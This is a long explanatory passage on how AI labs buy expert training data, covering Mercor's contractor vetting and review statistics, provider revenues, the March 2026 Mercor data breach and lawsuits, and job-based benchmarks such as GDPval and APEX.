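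AI interviews can also put off good candidates. Three quarters of the people micro1 invited never finished. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), cited by Aka and colleagues, reports a field experiment with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring a recorded, AI-assessed interview cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the most qualified applicants were among those most deterred. Busy law firm partners may well be put off too.

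### The paid trial

Some projects next require a work trial, a paid sample of the work that typically takes four to six hours. According to Mercor, the project lead judges the result, and candidates get no individual feedback. Mercor pays them even if they fail, unless the work is incomplete or clearly low-effort, but it pays each person for only one trial.

For the warehouse project, a good trial would give candidates a short contract and ask for three or four criteria. The project lead could then see who writes criteria that a model grader can apply, rather than ones that are too vague, such as "shows good judgement". Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that employers too often rely on "vibes", and agreed that giving people a project and grading it is the cleanest approach. Personnel research partly supports him. Aka and colleagues cite many studies in which structured tests of job-related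 behaviour predicted performance better than résumés or unstructured interviews.

Trials also cost little compared with the project. If candidates earn $85 an hour for a five-hour trial and half of them pass, finding 50 lawyers takes 100 trials and costs $42,500, about 7% of what the lawyers will earn from the project. But people try harder when they know someone is judging them, so a good trial doesn't guarantee good work in week six.

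Academic projects sometimes set a pass mark. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark about value dilemmas, required annotators to have a master's degree, score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book test and label 50 samples in close agreement with experts' answers. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, supervisors read the comments of candidates whose scores differed from the reference answers, which helps to separate a defensible opinion from a mistake.

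### Identity and contract

Mercor says the lawyers who pass must prove their identity with a government ID and a selfie. Outside firms then check for criminal convictions, sanctions, fraud lawsuits and professional discipline, depending on the country and the job. Mercor asks for seven years of addresses and says most checks through Certn, one of the two firms, take five to seven business days. Mercor withdraws the offer if a candidate fails. The lawyers also sign terms of work and a confidentiality agreement that assigns rights in what they produce.

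These checks help keep out impostors and people with a record of fraud, but a clean record isn't evidence that someone can review a contract. Impostors are also getting better. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that expert networks, which connect clients with specialists, now use extra screening and ask questions designed to trip up AI avatars. Even if a selfie matches an identity document, someone else may do the work the following week.

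Collecting this material also puts honest contractors at risk. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor after a data breach that allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

### Writing the tasks

On projects that use Mercor's RL Studio software, a specialist works as a writer or a reviewer. A writer on the warehouse project would enter the client's request, attach the draft contract and fill in the rubric, with one criterion per row. Mercor tells writers to list the criteria in the order of the expected reasoning.

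New writers normally work on one task at a time until a reviewer approves their first, which limits the damage from misunderstood instructions. For example, if a lawyer mistakenly thinks every rubric should reward length, the reviewer can correct this after one task instead of twenty.

Reviewers approve a task or send it back with comments. Standard projects also have separate stages for quality assurance and quality control. If 20% of submitted tasks contain a serious mistake and each check catches 60% of the mistakes that reach it, one check reduces the share to 8% and two reduce it to 3.2%. This assumes the second reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes the first one missed. If the first reviewer misses a problem because they don't know the relevant law, a second reviewer who doesn't know it either will miss it too.

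### Tasks with known answers

Rereading every piece of work is expensive, so project teams often check samples instead. One method is to mix in items whose answers the team already knows. Such items are hard to make for rubric writing, but they suit simpler judgements, such as whether a model's advice meets a criterion.

A test needs a fairly large number of items to be reliable. If each lawyer judges 20 hidden test items and needs 16 right to stay on the project, a lawyer who is right 90% of the time will fail about 4% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time will still pass about 24% of the time. More test items would reduce both errors, but they take up paid hours and contractors may start to recognise them. The known answers can also be wrong, in which case lawyers who spot the mistake are marked wrong.

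### Duplicate work and agreement beyond chance

Another method is to give the same items to two people and see how often they agree. This doesn't require known answers, but raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 200 tasks and each accepts 80% of them:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 145 | 15 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 15 | 25 |

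They agree on 170 tasks, or 85%. But two people who each accepted 80% at random would agree on 68%, because both would accept 64% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 32% disagreement, and the actual disagreement is 15%, so Cohen's kappa is 1 − 0.15/0.32, or about 0.53.

The table shows why 0.53 is a fairer summary than 85%. The provider is paying the reviewers to find bad tasks, but they mostly agree about the good ones. Of the 55 tasks that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 25.

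Kappa also varies with the share of items reviewers accept, so a provider can't use one pass mark for every project. If the same two reviewers each accepted half the tasks and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Chance agreement also matters when interpreting published figures. An expert who watched 60 of micro1's interviews agreed with the AI on 96.1% of judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. If both had said yes 90% of the time, they would have agreed on 82% by chance.

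### When disagreement is useful

Some teams remove people until agreement is high enough. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of common-sense judgements about time, five crowd workers labelled each item. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. While alpha was below 0.6, they used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence, discarded all of the lowest-ranked worker's labels and recalculated alpha. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove someone who is right when the others share a misconception. The final alpha isn't independent evidence of quality either, because the team kept removing people until it reached 0.6.

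Careful people often disagree about poetry or bedside manner, and the lab needs to know about that disagreement. Suppose seven out of ten poets prefer poem A to poem B. A reward model trained on all ten choices learns a gap of about 0.85 points between the poems' scores, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 70% preference for poem A. If the provider keeps only the majority's choices, every remaining choice favors poem A, so training keeps widening the gap and the model ends up predicting that almost nobody prefers poem B.

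The provider still has to tell unusual taste from carelessness. One way is to show people the same pair again a few weeks later. A poet with unusual taste will usually make the same choice and can explain it, while someone who picks at random will often switch.

### Model checks and AI-written work

Models can check far more work than people can. Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that they help Mercor notice when a contractor is tired or isn't making much effort. *Auto-Features* (2026), which presents a collection of car adverts with labelled features, shows how such checks can work. It used a language model to relabel 5,440 records and compared the results with the labels from 44 annotator accounts. Two accounts had unusually low agreement with the model, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23, compared with 0.64 between human annotators. People then read all 30 affected records and confirmed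 that the annotators had misread the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel.

The check found real mistakes, but replacing the 30 records raised overall agreement between people and the model only from 0.687 to 0.693. The team had also planned to flag an account only if it disagreed with both the model and other people, but that rule caught nobody because too few records had several human labels. One of the two accounts had labelled just six records, too few for a reliable kappa, so the manual review was essential.

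The method is riskier with specialists. A lab hires the logistics lawyer for expertise its model lacks, so the lawyer's disagreement with the model may be what the lab is paying for. Model checks are safer for finding signs of carelessness, such as contradictory ratings, missing files or the same explanation pasted into twenty tasks.

Another problem is that contractors can have a model do their work. Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* allows AI for grammar and light rephrasing, but not for judging model answers, writing explanations or predicting what code will do. One reason is that many prompts are designed to make the best models fail, so a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check an answer may get back the same mistake the lab wants to fix.

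The policy also claims that it is generally obvious whether a person or a model wrote something, but this is doubtful because off-the-shelf detectors weren't good enough in the Mechanical Turk study and models write better now. Mercor disables copy and paste in some tests and uses software to take screenshots of contractors' screens during paid work, but neither measure can detect a contractor retyping a chatbot's answer from a second device.

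When hiring, Foody would instead let candidates use every AI tool and record their screens as they build something, because that is closer to the real job. This makes sense for hiring a programmer but less so for buying expert judgement, since the lab can already get the model's opinion without paying a specialist.

### Spam, false identities and padded hours

Mercor says it also looks for other misconduct, including impersonation, shared accounts, multiple accounts, having someone else do the work and tampering with its tracking software. Since July 17, 2026, it has blocked logins through VPNs, which hide a user's location. This makes it harder for someone abroad to do a job restricted to the United States.

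Contractors paid by the hour can leave the timer running while they do something else, or use software that simulates activity. Paying a fixed price per task would remove that problem but would encourage people to rush or submit spam. Mercor can withhold pay for idle time, fraud and what it calls "garbage data", and it promises that a person will look at the screenshots and activity logs before deciding. These decisions are hard because a lawyer who takes 30 hours over a task that takes others 15 may be padding the bill or may be working more thoroughly.

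Mercor's conduct rules show which kinds of cheating the company worries about, but not how common they are or how often it catches them.

### Reviewers who know less than the writers

Layered review depends on reviewers being able to recognise good work. ByeByeOffice's copy of a *Scenario Reviewer* listing, which directs applicants to Mercor's guides, required only an undergraduate degree and two years of professional experience. Preferred backgrounds included editing, software testing and compliance. A reviewer with these qualifications can spot common problems, such as an unclear, incomplete or badly formatted rubric, but may not know whether a warehouse operator would accept a separate cap.

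Review could make the data worse if the reviewers knew less than the people they reviewed, though the listing doesn't prove that they did. Suppose a specialist is right about a yes-or-no point 90% of the time and a reviewer is right 70% of the time. If the reviewer always gets the final say, the finished data is right only 70% of the time. A provider can avoid this by letting generalists check the form and sending disputes about substance to another specialist. Mercor does sometimes require expertise from reviewers. For the technical reviewer job, it wanted people with a relevant technical background and experience of reinforcement learning environments.

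### Delivery and the end of the project

The lab runs its own checks when the tasks arrive. 虎嗅网 reports that model companies have begun to measure the return on the data they buy and to blacklist suppliers of bad data. One of their methods is an ablation, in which the lab trains two copies of a model, one with the new data and one without it but otherwise identically, and compares the results. If the copy trained on the 500 contract tasks gives no better advice than the other on contracts neither has seen, the purchase was probably a waste, even if the reviewers' kappa was high.

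An ablation measures the usefulness of data much more directly than any interview or agreement score. However, it evaluates a whole batch, so it can't identify which lawyers wrote poor rubrics unless the lab repeats it without their work, which is expensive. Random variation between training runs can also hide a small effect. Labs also have reason to test what they buy because 虎嗅网 has heard that some suppliers get experts to endorse synthetic data. If so, a famous expert's name on a dataset doesn't guarantee that the expert wrote any of it.

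Projects end when the work is finished, or when the lab changes its mind or runs out of budget. According to Mercor, contractors then lose access to the project's tools but keep their standing, unless there was fraud or poor performance. If a contractor misses deadlines or needs too many revisions, a project lead may set a trial period with specific targets before removing them. Projects can also end abruptly. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor told thousands of contractors in November 2025 that their work on a large Meta project was over.

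If the lab wants another 500 contract tasks, Mercor can start much faster. It already has the lawyers' interview results and a record of their approved work, and a background check stays valid for five years.

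## How the providers differ and what the labs pay for

A lab that wants 500 contract reviews can order them from Mercor or from several other firms that supply lawyers, and most large labs buy from more than one provider. Labs can also move their work quickly, as they did after Meta's deal with Scale AI, then one of the biggest providers, in June 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. The same month, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was withdrawing its work from Scale. According to Contrary Research, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts too.

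### Why rival labs left Scale AI

Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, so the deal didn't give it formal control. But a provider learns a lot about its customers. An order for contract reviews suggests that the lab's model gives poor commercial advice, the instructions show what the lab considers a good answer, and the prompts that the model fails on reveal its weaknesses. Meta was building models to compete with those of Scale's customers, and it now owned about half of Scale and employed its former chief executive. A rival lab could get similar work from a provider without those ties to Meta, so it didn't need proof that anything would leak before leaving Scale.

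Some of that work probably went to Mercor. SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) reports that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September. The deal can't explain all of Mercor's growth, because revenue was rising quickly before Meta bought its stake in Scale AI. The research firm Sacra's profile, *Mercor*, puts annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, so it nearly tripled in the three months to March.

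Meta also kept buying from Mercor after the deal, so even the company that owned nearly half of Scale wanted another supplier.

### What each provider started with

The providers entered this business in different ways. The table gives the latest revenue figure for each, mostly from Contrary Research. An annualised figure is revenue from a recent month or other short period, scaled up to a year.

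| Provider | What it started with | Newest revenue figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Large contractor pools for labelling images, later text | $870 million in 2024 |
| Surge AI | Managed labelling with strict quality control | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Mercor | Software for finding and interviewing job candidates | $3 billion annualised, October 2026 (Sacra's estimate) |
| Handshake | A job network for students and graduates | About $1 billion annualised, 2026 |
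| micro1 | Recruiting and vetting | $500 million annualised, August 2026 |
| Turing | A pool of programmers | About $300 million annualised |

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after a decade at Twitter, Google and Facebook, where he had struggled to get good labelled data. Turing used to place programmers with employers and moved into training data after OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help with a model that writes code. Snorkel AI, which grew out of research at Stanford University, began with software that applies experts' labelling rules to a whole dataset. One rule can sort thousands of contracts by type, but it can't produce a new rubric for each of them. In 2025 Snorkel also began selling data made by experts.

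These histories matter less than they used to because the firms now offer labs much the same services. Surge, Mercor and Turing, for instance, all recruit specialists and have started building environments.

### Which advantages customers pay for

Every provider claims to have excellent experts, so customers' behavior is better evidence than providers' claims. Network size is a particularly poor guide. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, describes more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. But according to The Star, Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors at a time, which is 0.6% of five million. Most of the others have presumably signed up and are waiting for work, or have stopped looking.

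Handshake's growth is better evidence that access to qualified people is valuable. The Information reports that its annualised revenue from AI training rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. Handshake was new to the data business, but it already had relationships with universities and their graduates. micro1 has also grown fast, after raising only $41.6 million. Labs were evidently willing to give large orders to firms with short track records, probably because they needed specialists quickly. Their growth also suggests that a competitor can copy the basic business fairly cheaply.

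Surge's prices are evidence that some labs will pay more for quality. Contrary Research says Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. Even so, Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and a contract with Google grew to more than $100 million a year. Labs can test what they buy, so they probably wouldn't keep paying such prices for ordinary data. But Surge's reputation for quality didn't keep every customer. OpenAI, a customer since 2021, dropped Surge in 2025 while keeping Mercor and another provider, Invisible.

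Research staff help providers find out where models fail. In July 2026, OpenAI cited Surge's GDP.pdf, a benchmark of document reasoning, when it released GPT-5.6, and Anthropic cited it and another Surge benchmark for two of its models. Customers' researchers therefore took Surge's tests seriously, though a lab can cite a benchmark without buying training data. Surge has a financial interest in the results because it can sell labs data to fix the weaknesses its benchmarks reveal.

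Some providers are more neutral than others. Nvidia, which makes its own AI models as well as chips, is both an investor in Mercor and a customer, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. All the investors in Mercor's November 2026 funding round together put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which bought them less than 4% of the company. A stake that small gives Nvidia much less influence than a 49% stake would, and Mercor's chief executive has stayed at the company.

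Providers also sell to both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China. Contrary Research reports that six leading Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. One of these companies is Surge, which also sells to the US Army and Air Force. If the US government extended export controls to training data, Surge might have to give up its Chinese customers.

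### Gross, retained and annualised revenue

Suppose labs pay a provider $10 million in June, and it pays $6.7 million of that to specialists. Its gross revenue for the month is $10 million, and its annualised gross revenue is 12 times that, or $120 million. It keeps $3.3 million, which has to cover staff, computing and all other costs before it makes a profit. Providers usually publicise annualised gross revenue because it is the biggest of these numbers.

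Revenue figures for Mercor differ widely. The company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That implies gross revenue of about $361 million for 2025. Sacra estimates that the annualised rate at the end of 2025 was $760 million, more than twice as much. Both figures can be right, because Mercor was growing fast and the annualised rate is based only on revenue at the end of the year.

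Foody said that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, or about $167 million a month (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). If revenue had grown by the same percentage every month from Sacra's December figure, the half-year total would have been about $690 million. The actual total was lower, so either most of the growth must have come late in the half or the June figure was based on an unusually good few weeks. Mercor's payments to contractors support a rate of about $2 billion. If it pays them $4 million a day and that is two thirds of gross revenue, customers are paying about $6 million a day, or $2.2 billion a year.

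The best account of how much revenue Mercor keeps is *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year") (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying contractors and any other direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If its margin for the first half of 2026 was between the two, Mercor kept $166–203 million of its $614 million revenue for that period. At June's revenue rate, its $20 billion valuation is ten times its annual gross revenue and about 30 times what it keeps.

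These distinctions also make it hard to rank the providers. Surge's latest published figure, $1.2 billion, is its revenue for all of 2024, so it isn't directly comparable to Mercor's $3 billion. Mercor's gross revenue for all of 2025 was less than a third of Surge's 2024 revenue.

Estimates of the whole market vary even more. Contrary Research cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for data labelling in 2026. That must be too low for what labs spend on human data, because the annualised revenues of Mercor, Handshake, micro1 and Turing alone total about $4.8 billion. Contrary Research's own estimate is $35–70 billion. It assumes that half of the roughly $700 billion that large American technology companies are investing in 2026 is for computing, and that data spending equals 10–20% of that half. The 10–20% figure comes from Turing's chief executive, who has an interest in making the market look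 big. Much of the $700 billion also pays for data centres used for purposes other than training models.

### What an hour of a specialist's time costs

If a provider's margin is m and contractor pay is its only direct cost, the lab pays the specialist's hourly rate divided by (1 − m). At a 33% margin, a specialist who earns $100 an hour costs the lab $100/0.67, or about $149. The $49 difference is 33% of the price and 49% of the specialist's pay.

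Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. The table shows the effect if the increase came entirely from higher prices or entirely from lower pay.

| Margin | Lab's cost if the specialist earns $100 | Specialist's pay if the lab pays $149 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (2025) | $137 | $109 |
| 33% (second quarter of 2026) | $149 | $100 |
| 46% (forecast for 2027) | $185 | $81 |
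| 56% (forecast for 2030) | $227 | $66 |

Labs and specialists would both resist changes this large, but a provider can also raise its margin by selling the same work more than once. Surge sells ready-made datasets, and Mercor's website advertises "off-the-shelf data". The lawyers earn $637,500 for the 500 contract reviews, so at a 33% margin, one lab would pay about $951,000. If the provider instead sold the set to two labs at a 40% discount, each would pay about $571,000, and the margin would rise to 44% without changing what the lawyers earn.

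If labs bought the same data, each would save money but lose exclusivity, because a competitor could teach its model the same skill. If one lab used the tasks as a private test while another trained on them, comparing the two models on those tasks would mean very little. Exclusive data is therefore worth most when it covers a weakness that rivals haven't found yet.

### Dependence on a few buyers

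Mercor earned $559 million, about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, along with the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. With so few buyers, one customer's decision can cost a provider a large part of its income. Meta accounted for $150 million of Surge's revenue in 2024, or an eighth of the total.

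Mercor wants to reduce this dependence by selling to ordinary companies. Foody argues that these companies will increasingly adapt open models to their own work and will need experts to test and train the models. According to 茄子, Mercor's fundraising material lists the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. In the same material, Mercor forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies will together bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Riley reports that Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in Mercor's latest round, also expects a shift as open models improve. The people making these forecasts profit if investors believe them, and in mid-2026 less than a tenth of Mercor's revenue came from such customers.

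### When labs do the hiring

A lab could avoid the provider's share by hiring specialists directly. For someone who earns $100 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year, that share comes to about $98,500. But the lab has to pay an employee even when there is no work to do. If benefits and payroll taxes add 25%, each paid hour costs the lab $125, compared with about $149 for an hour of work through the provider. Hiring directly then saves money only if the employee has useful work for at least 84% of paid hours (125/149), not counting the cost of recruiting and management.

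Labs constantly need help with code, so a programmer might have enough work all year. But the warehouse project needs 50 lawyers for ten weeks, and the next order may be for toxicologists. A provider can spread its recruiting costs over several labs and offer the lawyers other work when the project ends. Direct hiring makes more sense when a lab needs the same expertise continuously, or is especially worried about revealing its model's weaknesses to a supplier that also works for its rivals.

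Labs can also divide the work with a provider. OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through outside firms but screened and trained them itself. It has since built its own network of clinicians for its work on sensitive conversations, which gives it direct access to people it will need for every new model.

Elon Musk's xAI had its own large team of raters, called AI tutors. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 of them, mostly generalists, and xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Employing raters directly evidently hadn't removed the need to keep changing who did the work. If a provider had supplied the tutors, xAI could have ended the contract instead of carrying out the layoffs itself.

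Cohere also moved its data work in-house, dropping Surge in 2023 even though it had seen "big lifts" in performance from Surge's data. Uber, which isn't a frontier lab, did the same after leaving Scale. Meta used AI to create and label much of the data for its Llama 4 model. But OpenAI didn't replace Scale or Surge solely with its own staff, and Mercor's revenue from model makers was still growing fast in 2026. Most large labs seem to do some direct hiring but buy a lot from outside providers.

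### The breach at Mercor

Using an outside provider also means trusting its security. In July 2025, two of Surge's internal documents leaked, including a list of websites that its contractors should use or avoid when training Anthropic's Claude. Mercor had a much more serious breach in March 2026.

The attackers started with other companies' software. A group called TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI models. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them. This probably happened on March 24, the date LiteLLM gave, according to TechInformed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives March 27, but Mercor's *Notice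 of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access to its systems from March 24 to 30.

According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor confirmed the breach at the end of March and was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reports that samples on the gang's website appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The lawsuits describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of candidates and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Mercor hasn't confirmed any of these sizes.

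Mercor's notice confirms that the intruder downloaded personal data and offers the people affected two years of free credit monitoring. In a public statement the same day, June 25, Mercor (2026) said that the breach affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. One of the lawsuits alleges that more than 40,000 people were exposed. The two accounts are compatible, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million.

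The labs worried more that the stolen files might reveal how they select data and train their models. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Mercor said in June that the effect on its customers' information was very limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

A spokesman confirmed to Bindley (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *USA*, that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. The pause was still in place in late July, according to 茄子, but *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, from the security publication Teiss, reports that Meta has ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor claimed in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us," which is hard to reconcile with either account unless Mercor doesn't count Meta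 as a frontier lab.

The breach evidently didn't stop Mercor's growth. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was discussing a valuation twice that of the previous October. It got that valuation in November. Scale lost several major customers because of who owned it, while Mercor seems to have permanently lost only Meta after a theft. The difference is that a provider can fix its security but can't remove a conflict of interest while it has the same owner. Meta could also leave more easily than most customers because it owned nearly half of another provider.

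### Where the lawsuits stand

Contractors began suing within days. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in federal court in Northern California in April, with claims including negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract. Bindley counted at least seven by April 22. One of them, *Ananthula v. Mercor*, was filed on April 21. Hausfeld, one of the law firms behind it, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that, besides claims over the theft, the suit alleges Mercor used the data to build employment profiles that contractors couldn't properly see, correct or challenge. It also includes a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on background checks. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

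These cases appear to be at an early stage, with no sign of a ruling on the merits or a settlement. They may not stay in court, because Mercor's contractor agreement requires arbitration, a private process in which each person normally brings a separate claim. ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, is therefore recruiting contractors for a mass arbitration campaign. In June, Mercor relied on its arbitration clause in a separate case about whether it should treat its contractors as employees, asking a federal judge in Texas to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

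## 2025 and 2026: testing models on work drawn from real jobs

A lab buys 500 contract reviews because it wants a model whose advice a vaccine maker would pay for, but until 2025 it had few ways to measure whether it had succeeded. The best-known benchmarks were exams. On Conversations with Tyler, Foody complained that researchers were focused on tests such as GPQA and olympiad mathematics, which had little to do with what customers wanted. Labs and providers then began testing models on samples of paid work.

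Some statistical evidence supports the complaint. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looks for a few underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain why models' scores on certain benchmarks rise and fall together. A benchmark's loading on a factor is roughly how strongly its scores follow that factor. After adjusting for newer models being better at everything, OpenAI's GDPval, which samples work from 44 occupations, had a loading of 0.84 on a factor for realistic work with tools but only 0.13 on a factor for academic knowledge. A lab that knew only its model's exam results would therefore know fairly little about how well the model did realistic work.

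### Why labs improve what they measure

An evaluation also affects what a model learns, even if the model never trains on the test's own tasks. Researchers test many versions of a model during development, keep the changes that raise its scores, and order more data of the kind it gets wrong. Suppose a lab adds contract reviews to its regular tests and finds that its model deletes liability caps too often. The lab can order a few hundred tasks in which that mistake loses points, train the model on them and test again. If the model's reviews also include advice to sign before negotiating, but no criterion covers this, that advice doesn't lower the score and nobody orders data to fix it.

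Foody said researchers could "hill climb" a good test, meaning raise the score through many small improvements, amazingly fast. But tests become less useful over time. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024 and stopped using it for its best models eighteen months later. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that test material was increasingly leaking into training data, a problem known as contamination.

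### How OpenAI built GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. GPT-4o classified every task listed for an occupation in a US government database, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

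The specialists who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience, and they averaged 14. They also needed a record of promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work a specialist produced in response. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

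The 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, take a professional about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. After automated screening, each task went through at least three human reviews and five on average, and the writers revised it between reviews. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks, which it calls the gold subset.

To grade a model, Patwardhan and colleagues showed a specialist in the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The specialist ranked the pieces and explained the ranking. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three people graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Testing one model this way could take about 2,000 hours, or a full working year for one person, though ranking several pieces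 of work together would reduce the total.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### From 47.6% to 74%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat formatting may have swayed graders even when the content was no better. This is a reasonable worry, but clients care about formatting too.

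Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained by OpenAI agreed with them 66% of the time. Verdicts on GPT-5's losses also depended on who was judging. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other specialists to rate a sample of these losses, the specialists judged the model's work better than the human version in 23% of ratings. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In most of the rest, they considered it usable but weaker than the human version. The headline score does not distinguish between losses by severity.

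The paper also gives a small example of an evaluation leading to an improvement. Graders' comments showed that GPT-5 often lost because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The team wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting them. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points, but serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%.

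By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). OpenAI has since put less weight on the test. It gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured newer tests such as AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam.

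Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. A model compares the work of different models, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings don't measure how close a model is to a professional, because no human work is included. *WorkPilot Performance Lifted by 112,000 AI Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports that training on automatically generated work tasks raised one model's rating from 879 to 1565. On the usual Elo scale, that 686-point gap means the judge would prefer the trained model's work to the original's about 98% of the time. Nobody has tested whether the improvement carries over to tasks unlike the generated ones.

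### How much time a win saves

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, but someone still had to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed if a specialist lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R the review time, w the share of tasks on which the model beats the professional, and H the professional's time without AI. On the gold subset, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won on 39% of tasks, so the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone.

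| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with one attempt, checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o slowed people down. With the same review time, GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate would give a speed-up of about 1.5. As long as each result took 109 minutes to check, even a model that always won would give a speed-up of at most about 3.7 (404/109).

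The formula underestimates the models' usefulness in some ways, since people can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and they get faster at reviewing with practice. But it also overestimates their usefulness by leaving out the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

### APEX and APEX-Agents

Mercor's AI Productivity Index, or APEX, covers fewer jobs. Khan, Richards and colleagues (2025) describe an extended version that covers investment banking associates, management consultants, associates at large law firms and primary care doctors. Mercor's co-authors include the law professor Cass Sunstein and the cardiologist Eric Topol, who helped Mercor decide how to divide up their fields.

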